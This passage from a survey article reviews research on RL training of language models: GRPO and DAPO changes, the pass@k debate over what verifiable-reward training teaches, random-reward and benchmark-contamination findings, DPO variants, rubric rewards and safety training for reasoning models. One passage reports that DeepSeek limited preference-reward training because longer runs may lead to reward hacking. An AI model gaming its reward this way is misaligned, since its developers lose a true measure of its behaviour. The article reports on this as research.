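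Liu and colleagues note that, apart from a scaling factor, the corrected formula computes the same advantage as RLOO, a method other researchers had already proposed in 2024 for learning from human feedback.

### DAPO's changes to GRPO

Yu and colleagues began with plain GRPO, and their model scored 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's. They suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out important details. They then added changes one at a time, so each score in the table reflects all the changes up to that row.

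| Version | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalize very long answers gradually | 41 |
| Average over all tokens in the group | 42 |
| Replace uninformative questions (full DAPO) | 50 |

Cutting off overlong answers makes rewards noisy. An answer that reaches the length limit stops before giving a result, so a verifier marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. To fix this, Yu and colleagues first left such answers out of the update. They then introduced a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point, on a scale where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1.

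The change to clipping addresses a loss of variety. In early runs, the model soon wrote nearly identical answers to the same question, which left GRPO with little to compare. GRPO normally stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it exceeds 20%. This mostly holds back unlikely tokens, since a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, while one with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Yu and colleagues raised the limit to 28% for increases but kept it at 20% for decreases, because loosening the lower limit would have let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

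DAPO averages over all the tokens in a group, which addresses the same length bias that Liu and colleagues found. In a group with one answer of 100 tokens and another of 1,000, GRPO gives each answer half the weight, while DAPO gives the longer one ten-elevenths. The change added only one point, but Yu and colleagues report that it made training more stable.

The largest gain came from dynamic sampling. As the model improves, there are more questions for which all its sampled answers are correct. These questions provide no training signal in GRPO, so the useful part of each batch shrinks. DAPO discards them, along with questions that the model never gets right, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. This requires generating more answers per step, but the model reached the same accuracy in fewer steps and less time.

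The size of each gain depends partly on the order in which Yu and colleagues added the changes. Dynamic sampling might have shown a smaller gain if they had added it first. One percentage point on AIME 2024 is less than a third of a problem.

Yu and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, since the penalty matters less with a verifier than with a reward model. To make the verifier reliable, they had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number. For example, one problem's answer was 11 − 2√6. The new version asks for the answer in the form k − m√n and then for k + m + n, which is 19.

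### Variants up to late 2026

*SimpleTIR* (2025) cites two later variants from July 2025, Group Sequence Policy Optimization and Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, another variant, appeared in October 2026.

In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University present a variant that addresses the small number of answers researchers can generate per question. The mean score of four answers is a poor estimate of how hard a question is. If the model gets a question right half the time, all four answers will be right or all four wrong one time in eight. The variant therefore blends each question's mean with the mean of the whole batch, and relies more on the batch when the individual means are noisier. It needs no extra settings and fits into existing programs. The researchers tested it on Qwen models trained with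 DAPO's 17,000 problems, and left out the division by standard deviation, which by then looked unnecessary.

### How this compares with the DPO variants

The work closely resembles the many DPO variants published in 2024. Researchers again changed one or two terms of a known formula, trained a familiar base model on a public dataset and reported a higher score on a standard test.

The choice of algorithm may again have mattered less than you would expect from the number of papers on it. The HKUST group found that PPO and GRPO reached similar scores on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Open-Reasoner-Zero matched DeepSeek without GRPO. DAPO's 20-point gain is large, but most of it only brought the score up to what DeepSeek had already achieved.

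Scoring models against known answers avoided two biases GPT-4 had shown when grading chat, where it favoured wordy writing and models trained on its own output. But scores on a test as short as AIME 2024 vary widely between runs. HKUST's version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.0% in a single run but averaged 24.0% over 32. A new variant could easily appear better by luck if its developers reported only one run.

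The R1 method differs from DPO most clearly in how much computation it needs. DPO trains on existing answers, whereas 100 training steps at HKUST's settings require generating about 820,000 new ones. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight A100 processors, or 216 processor-hours, and described this as a minimal recipe. Zephyr, a model of the same size, had taken 32 to 64 processor-hours on the same kind of processor. Generating more answers per question also improved results. In HKUST's tests on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average score was about six points higher with 32 answers per question than with eight, and training was unstable with four or fewer.

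Universities could still run small experiments. nano-verl's *Hardware Resource Needed for RL* lists GRPO runs on two H800 processors for a 7-billion-parameter model and four for a 14-billion-parameter model. However, Hugging Face's original code assumed eight H100s in one computer, and many research clusters have only four, so *Open R1* was written as a guide to running the project on other machines. The two projects that matched DeepSeek at 32 billion parameters each had a company as a partner. Both compared their results with DeepSeek's 47%, and Yu and colleagues described their aim as "industry-level RL results".

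Most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used one company's base models, the Qwen2.5 series, whereas DPO researchers had mostly used Mistral and Llama. Qwen was a practical choice because GRPO needs a model that sometimes succeeds. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Qwen models were the most likely to find a correct answer within eight attempts, ahead even of DeepSeek-V3-Base. In HKUST's experiments, training doubled Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 39.7% to 79.2% but left its AIME average at 0.2%, while Qwen2.5-7B's AIME average rose from 0.3% to 15.6%.

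Qwen's existing mathematical ability makes the gains from reinforcement learning harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B five mathematics tests before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 38.2% when they supplied only the question, and 0.0% when they put the question in DeepSeek's R1-Zero template. They suspect that Alibaba had pretrained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, and that the unfamiliar template disrupted an ability it already had. Researchers who used the template score as their baseline could therefore mistake the recovery of that ability for new reasoning.

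## 2025 to 2026: tests of what verifiable-reward training teaches

While some university researchers were improving GRPO, others were asking what it teaches a model. DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's self-checking as reasoning that emerged during training, and the model's scores had risen. But scores can also rise because a model more reliably finds answers it already found occasionally, or because the test is flawed.

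### Base models overtake trained ones

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and a base model solves each of them in 10% of its attempts. Its pass@1, the chance of success with a single attempt, is 10%. Its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.9^64, or 99.9%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@64 falls to 50% because B stays unsolved. The base model has the higher score from seven attempts onward.

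Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They mostly tested models that others had released, including the HKUST group's SimpleRL-Zoo models, DAPO and a model trained with Dr. GRPO, and sampled up to 1,024 answers to each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Tests of programming and of mathematics with images gave similar results.

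They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Test problems, pass@1 (%) | Test problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
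| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 on the test problems nearly tripled, but the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by about 43. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already write, and that it often narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Their evidence for the narrowing is weaker. One of the six algorithms they compared, Reinforce++, finished about half a point above the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets, though none of the six widened the range by much.

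A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which becomes a serious problem when it gets many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had answered seven of these correctly, five of them with at least one sound solution, and one other case was ambiguous. The trained model had answered six correctly, four of them with a sound solution. The sample is small, but programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

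By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1's worked solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation can give a model solutions it would never have found itself, which fits DeepSeek's finding that small models gained more from training on R1's examples than from reinforcement learning.

### Longer training and sounder reasoning

One reply came from Nvidia researchers, who suggested that earlier studies had kept to a single subject, such as mathematics, and ended training before the model could really explore. In ProRL, published in May 2025, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the trained model reached solutions that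 sampling from the base model did not, and gained most where the base model had struggled. The Nvidia researchers also acknowledged some loss in pass@k, so ProRL partly supports both sides.

Another reply was that pass@k measures the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. The work came from Microsoft Research Asia, with interns from Peking University and other universities. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. By this measure, DAPO's model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

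They also explain why a reward for answers alone should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and p the share of answers with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ for sound reasoning, and −p(α − β) / σ for unsound reasoning

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is 90%, β is 20% and a fifth of the answers are sound, the averages are +1.18 and −0.30. Training favours sound reasoning whenever it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

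This is a good argument that RLVR does more than reward lucky guesses. It doesn't show that the model learns anything new, because the formula describes how sound solutions become more common once the model has produced some. The experiment is stronger evidence, but it relies on a small AI judge, and Yue and colleagues found by hand that the base model had produced sound solutions to most of the hard problems they checked.

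### What is settled

Work published in 2026 made the main limitation clearer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, from the company Cognichip AI and the University of Toronto, describe GRPO as a kind of natural selection among a model's answers. If b is the share of bad answers to a prompt, it changes over time at the rate

−η · (J / σ) · b²(1 − b)²

Here η is the learning rate, and J is the verifier's chance of accepting a right answer minus its chance of accepting a wrong one. When every answer is bad, b is 1 and the rate of change is zero, as it is in GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong. In *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2026), Suk and Duan of New York University likewise guarantee convergence only for prompts that the model sometimes answers correctly.

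The equation treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all problems, so training on one may help it solve another. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model. It proposes testing whether problems that the base model fails to solve in a large number of attempts become solvable within the same number after training.

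It is now well established that ordinary RLVR, at the scale of most academic experiments, mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Whether longer or better-designed training adds abilities remains open. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li et al., March 2026) still called the question "debatable".

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in two. The base model would have only a 0.1% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts, so the ability counts as new under the pass@k test. It doesn't count as new if the question is whether the base model could ever have written the solution, even though the improvement is enormous for a user. The models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger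 training runs at leading companies.

### Random rewards

In June 2025, a group led from the University of Washington gave rewards by coin toss instead of using a verifier. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Reward | Answers that earn it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
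|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the known solution | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in a box, as the prompt asks | 13.8 |

Unlike the Qwen models, the two OLMo2 models gained significantly only from correct rewards, and random or incorrect rewards left the Llama models about where they were or made them worse. Two published methods that need very little supervision, one of which trains on a single example, also worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others. Many papers had drawn conclusions about RLVR from Qwen alone, so their findings may not hold for other models.

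Shao and colleagues explain the Qwen results by what they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python in the middle of a solution, although it cannot run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

If accuracy had stayed the same for answers with and without code, raising the share that used code reasoning from 65% to 90% would have increased the score from 49.4% to 57.6%, or to 60.9% if the share had reached 100%. More frequent code reasoning alone therefore accounts for roughly 8 to 12 of the 21 points gained with random rewards. The rest must have come from higher accuracy in one or both kinds of answer.

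Random rewards should not favour any habit, because the upward and downward pushes on each token's probability should cancel out. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in the abstract of their first version, but the revised *Spurious Rewards* of February 2026 attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping. When a token's probability moves past either limit, clipping removes the pushes that would move it further out but leaves those that bring it back.

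Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that a token that is already very likely cannot reach the upper limit, so only the upward correction applies to it, whereas a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits. Training therefore makes the model even more likely to write what it was already likely to write.

Some of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. A follow-up post by the same researchers, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training.

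### Test problems that Qwen had seen

Wu and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, suspected that Qwen had memorized the tests. They gave models the beginning of a problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B, given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed a MATH-500 question about perfect powers word for word and then solved it. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly when given the first 60%.

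| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Its sharp drop on newer tests is strong evidence that the older ones were in its training data. Tu and colleagues later repeated the probe and used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a control. Qwen2.5-32B completed 23% of those questions exactly and a Llama model completed 20%, so Qwen is not simply better at completing text in general.

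Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions at random, which no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards seemed to work. *Spurious Rewards* partly fits this explanation. Random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

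With correct rewards, the trained model also beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. This is at most weak evidence against Yue and colleagues, because 16 attempts is a small number and the reward was unusual. Exact answers to such sums are so rare that Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers, so the model could learn from problems it never got exactly right.

Other researchers do not accept contamination as a full explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards outside contaminated settings and on models other than Qwen, and finds the clipping bias too small to drive learning directly. Clipping does make the model's output less varied, but the paper finds that reduced variety alone does not raise scores. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), by contrast, investigates the memorization hypothesis by looking inside the model for the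 switch from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the questions came with an instruction to show reasoning and give a final number. The paper proposes that the instruction alone can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review, compares the explanations based on clipping, contamination and the strength of the model. It calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

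Under Rad and colleagues' equation, a coin-toss reward has J = 0 and should produce no learning, so the Qwen gains must come from something their mathematical model omits. Whichever explanation is right, a Qwen2.5 model's gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a new reward or algorithm works. Suk and Duan nevertheless tested their theory on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Contamination also affects the pass@k dispute, because a base model that has memorized an answer will appear able to solve the problem. The main result still holds, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of the problems on Minerva, where the base model's lead was large, and the programming problems that Yue and colleagues used were fairly recent.

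### Seeds, budgets and hidden costs

If a model had an even chance of solving each of AIME's 30 problems, its score on a single run would typically vary by about nine points either way. Averaging 32 runs would reduce that to 1.6 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published models under the same settings with several random seeds, and some prominent gains shrank or disappeared. Tu and colleagues, who draw on that work, estimate that the seed and sampling settings alone can shift an AIME score by three to five points.

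Tu and colleagues ran their own comparison for a September 2025 position paper. They averaged each model's results over 32 attempts per problem and used the same family of prompts and the same verifier for every model.

| Model | AIME 2024, as reported (%) | AIME 2024, retested (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 |
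| ProRL's 1.5B model | 48.1 | 45.6 |
| DAPO (32B) | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Most of the reported scores were too high, though DAPO's was slightly low. Open-RS3's score fell by a third. DeepScaleR's developers said their model surpassed o1-preview, but on this exam both of its scores are below the 44.6% that OpenAI published for o1-preview. The original reports used different sampling settings and sometimes different measures, so the gaps show how sensitive the scores are to these choices and do not prove anyone cheated. Tu and colleagues also object to papers that give the trained model many attempts but the base model only one or a few.

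The side effects of RLVR have been described as a tax. One is that trained models leave far fewer questions unanswered. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 left 81. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy on the questions that both Qwen models attempted stayed at about 17%. A model can therefore score higher by attempting more questions, without any gain in factual knowledge.

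It is unclear whether RLVR caused the change. A Qwen model that had only been distilled from R1 left 76 questions unanswered, so nearly all of the change appeared without reinforcement learning. R1 was also more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on shared questions (34.6% versus 27.5%), and its confidence better matched its accuracy. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR. They also cite evidence that long chains of thought make models worse at following instructions, easier to manipulate and more likely to reveal private information.

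They propose a minimum standard for papers on RLVR. Researchers should give the base and trained models equal numbers of attempts, use at least three seeds, report how often each model declines to answer, and include at least one check for memorization. They still regard RLVR as effective for checkable tasks. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of RLVR's gain outside its training subject comes only from answer format.

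### University researchers as critics

These researchers studied a method and models developed in industry. GRPO came from DeepSeek, and most of the base models came from Alibaba. Testing the method also took less compute than competing with it. Sampling 1,024 answers to each of 30 AIME problems produces about 31,000 answers, less than 4% of the number required for 100 training steps at HKUST's settings.

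Their conclusions were largely original. Nothing in the announcements of o1 or R1 suggested that random rewards could work almost as well as verified ones, or that the most popular base model for such research had memorized much of a standard test. The pass@k result was less new, because *DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar trend in 2024, though only for one model on two tests. University students working as interns had led that paper. Yue and colleagues showed that the pattern held across model families, algorithms and subjects, and their paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025.

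The critics and defenders overlapped. Companies produced the two main replies to Yue and colleagues, but Yejin Choi of Stanford co-wrote both ProRL and the paper on hidden costs. Lambert, who led the project that named RLVR, co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*. University researchers could study a subject that industry had chosen and still dispute what companies said about it.

Most of the criticism was about capability. Yue and colleagues call for better exploration and multi-turn training, Shao and colleagues want tests on more model families, and Wu and colleagues ask for uncontaminated benchmarks. All of these would help researchers build or measure better reasoning models, whether or not they are concerned with alignment in either sense.

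## 2025 to 2026: preference and safety training in reasoning models

DeepSeek used preferences in training R1 but not R1-Zero. In the last stage of R1's training, verifiers scored the reasoning tasks and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, scored everything else. Some developers of later reasoning models also kept preference training, though not always for its original purpose. New kinds of reward have made preference training harder to distinguish from RLVR.

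### R1's last 400 steps

To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek's researchers had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because judges tend to favour one position. The researchers averaged the verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear winner, and kept the chosen answers about as long as the rejected ones. The remaining 66,000 pairs reflected a language model's preferences, not people's. They trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers individually labelled safe or unsafe, instead of on comparisons.

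In DeepSeek-R1's training, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary of each answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety reward model scored the reasoning as well. OpenAI had not trained the chain of thought of its earlier model, o1, to follow the company's policies.

This stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a version updated after R1's release, adds that a model's reasoning skills are fragile at first, and that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made those skills solid.

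### Olmo 3 keeps DPO for a new reason

The Allen Institute for AI used DPO before RLVR in Tülu 3 and again in its next model, OLMo 2 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Olmo 3* that by late 2025 most recent reasoning models had left out preference training, because researchers had mainly seen it as a way to match human values. They name SmolLM3 as an exception.

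Ettinger and colleagues kept DPO to make the model more capable. For each of 200,000 prompts, they took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, assuming the larger model's answer was better. The table shows what each stage added to their 7-billion-parameter model. The average covers ten tests.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (checkable instructions) |
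|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Instruction tuning, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points to the average and RLVR alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, nearly the sum of the two, so neither made the other redundant. The figures come from single runs, so small differences on individual tests are unreliable.

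The gain from DPO depended on the contrast between the answers. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on Qwen3 32B's answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, paired with the small model's, instead raised the average to 72.9. DPO also improved pass@k on AIME for up to 32 attempts, which Ettinger and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model could solve a wider range of problems. But 32 attempts are too few to be sure, since Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds to overtake the trained ones.

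The last stage of Olmo 3's training was only partly RLVR. About a fifth of its 105,000 prompts were general chat. A Qwen model scored the answers to these from 0 to 1, sometimes without a reference answer. Training only on checkable instructions raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, and training on the full mix of prompts avoided this trade-off.

### Learning from pairs of weak answers

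Olmo 3's preference data uses a method from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than what it already writes.

Their simplest experiment counted bold headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 per answer. Instruction tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, because the model imitated the examples. DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected increased it to 81.1, with nearly every word in its own heading. Swapping chosen and rejected reduced it to 1.1. In both cases, DPO taught the model the direction of the difference between the examples, and the model went past both of them.

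For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after instruction tuning and replaced its preference data. The Tülu team had used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from Qwen2.5 3B with answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B, and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. The model's average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 with the original data.

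Qwen2.5 3B was weak on average, but it scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the Tülu model's 31.2. The Tülu model's 11-point gain on that test could therefore have come from training on better answers. GSM8K is a cleaner example because Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 there, well below the Tülu model's 76.0. DPO on pairs of answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B and a 0.5-billion-parameter model still raised the Tülu model's score to 79.8.

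Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier that learns from two imperfect teachers. Each teacher's labels push the student partly towards the truth and partly towards the teacher's mistakes. Subtracting the worse teacher's push from the better one's leaves a net push towards the truth. The leftover mistakes can still do harm, but in a model with many dimensions they rarely line up with the student's own. The researchers prove that under these conditions the student will probably improve, even if it is already better than both teachers.

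The Tülu model got worse when it was trained on pairs whose chosen answers came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and whose rejected answers came from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter version. Both answers became less likely during training, as in the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were so good that DPO taught the model to avoid good behaviour.

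### A rubric from prompt to score

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed computing the reward for answers to such requests from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria specific to the prompt.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. A rubric might have four criteria, and a judge model could mark each as met (1) or not met (0):

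| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not recommend chlorine bleach, which damages wool | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Says to blot the stain and not rub it | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Says to use cool water | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Is no longer than 150 words | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, A scores 11/12 (0.92) and B scores 7/12 (0.58). GRPO can use these scores like any other rewards. If two more answers to the same prompt each score 9/12, the group's mean is 0.75 and its standard deviation is 0.118. The advantages are +1.41 for A, −1.41 for B and zero for the other two.

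A program could check the word limit, so a rubric with only that criterion would be an ordinary verifier. *Rubrics as Rewards* accordingly treats RLVR as the special case of a rubric with one checkable criterion. The rest of the rubric depends on judgment. A reader can see why B scored lower, which a single number from a reward model would not show, but the preferences are now in the criteria and their weights, because somebody had to decide that avoiding bleach matters five times as much as being brief.

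*Rubrics as Rewards* later appeared at ICLR 2026, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* continued to develop the approach in November 2026. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that one group combined verifiers for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones and got better results than with either alone. Another group used rubrics in mathematics to penalize faulty steps that checking the final answer would miss.

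### Reasoning under a preference reward

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) combined the reward model from RLHF with the long chain of thought from RLVR. Their models reasoned before answering ordinary requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the answers. They used only about 7,500 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots. For every model that reasoned, they trained another the same way without reasoning. The table shows the average score on three chat tests after a short round of instruction tuning and then GRPO.

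| Starting model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 |

Reasoning also helped with PPO and with online DPO, which uses response pairs newly generated by the current policy. But on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the model trained from Qwen2.5-7B scored lower with reasoning (67.3) than without it (72.8).

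Bhaskar and colleagues also tested models that others had trained for mathematics, including one from the HKUST group and several that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. These scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than the models that had learned to reason under a preference reward, so learning to reason about mathematics did not replace preference training for open-ended requests.

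### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO was close to preference optimization all along. Consider again a group of eight answers, two of them correct. The correct answers have advantages of +1.73 each and the wrong ones −0.58 each, so the totals on the two sides are equal, at 3.46. Dividing by the eight answers gives the update, leaving aside answer length:

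0.433 × (average push towards a correct answer − average push towards a wrong answer)

A push towards an answer is the change in the model's parameters that would make the answer more likely. If p is the share of correct answers, the factor in front is √(p(1 − p)). The DPO update for one pair has the same form:

β · σ(−margin) × (push towards the chosen answer − push towards the rejected answer)

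The margin is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that, with binary rewards and no clipping, both updates are averages of such differences with positive weights, and that only the weights differ.

If the contrast between answers is what matters, two answers per question should be enough. Wu and colleagues tested this on three Qwen-based models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. With two answers per question instead of 16, the models kept 98.1% of the average score and took 21% of the training time. Some scores fell much more. One 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 47% of the AIME 2025 problems within 32 attempts after training with pairs, compared with 56% after training with groups of 16.

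*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that pairs are poorly suited to hard questions. If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a pair contains one right and one wrong answer only 18% of the time, while a group of 16 contains both kinds 81% of the time. Wu and colleagues reply that eight pairs are at least as likely as one group of 16 to include a right answer. That is true when the total number of answers is the same, but in their main experiment, training with pairs used only an eighth as many answers as training with groups of 16. Their result on Qwen also may not carry over to other models, since the HKUST group had found training unstable on a Mistral model with four or fewer answers per question.

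The two methods can still lead to very different models. GRPO gives the most weight to questions that the model gets right half the time, whereas DPO gives the most to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. DPO also trains on answers from a dataset, and its loss may not penalize an answer outside that dataset, as in the earlier example with three possible answers. With GRPO, a policy that favoured such an answer would generate it during training, and the verifier would give it a low reward if it was wrong. The theory leaves out the KL penalty, partial scores such as those from a rubric, and clipping, which may explain some of the gains from random rewards.

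The equivalence therefore applies only to the form of the update, and a verifier's output is still different from a human preference. The equivalence does suggest that moving from DPO to GRPO was a smaller technical change than the names imply, and that the tasks, the source of reward and the computing required changed more.

### Safety training for models that reason

OpenAI published a method called deliberative alignment in December 2024, a month before R1. Melody Guan and colleagues taught models the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before answering. They hoped that better reasoning would also make the models safer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after this training to the base model, and uses this attribution to improve safety when the model answers.

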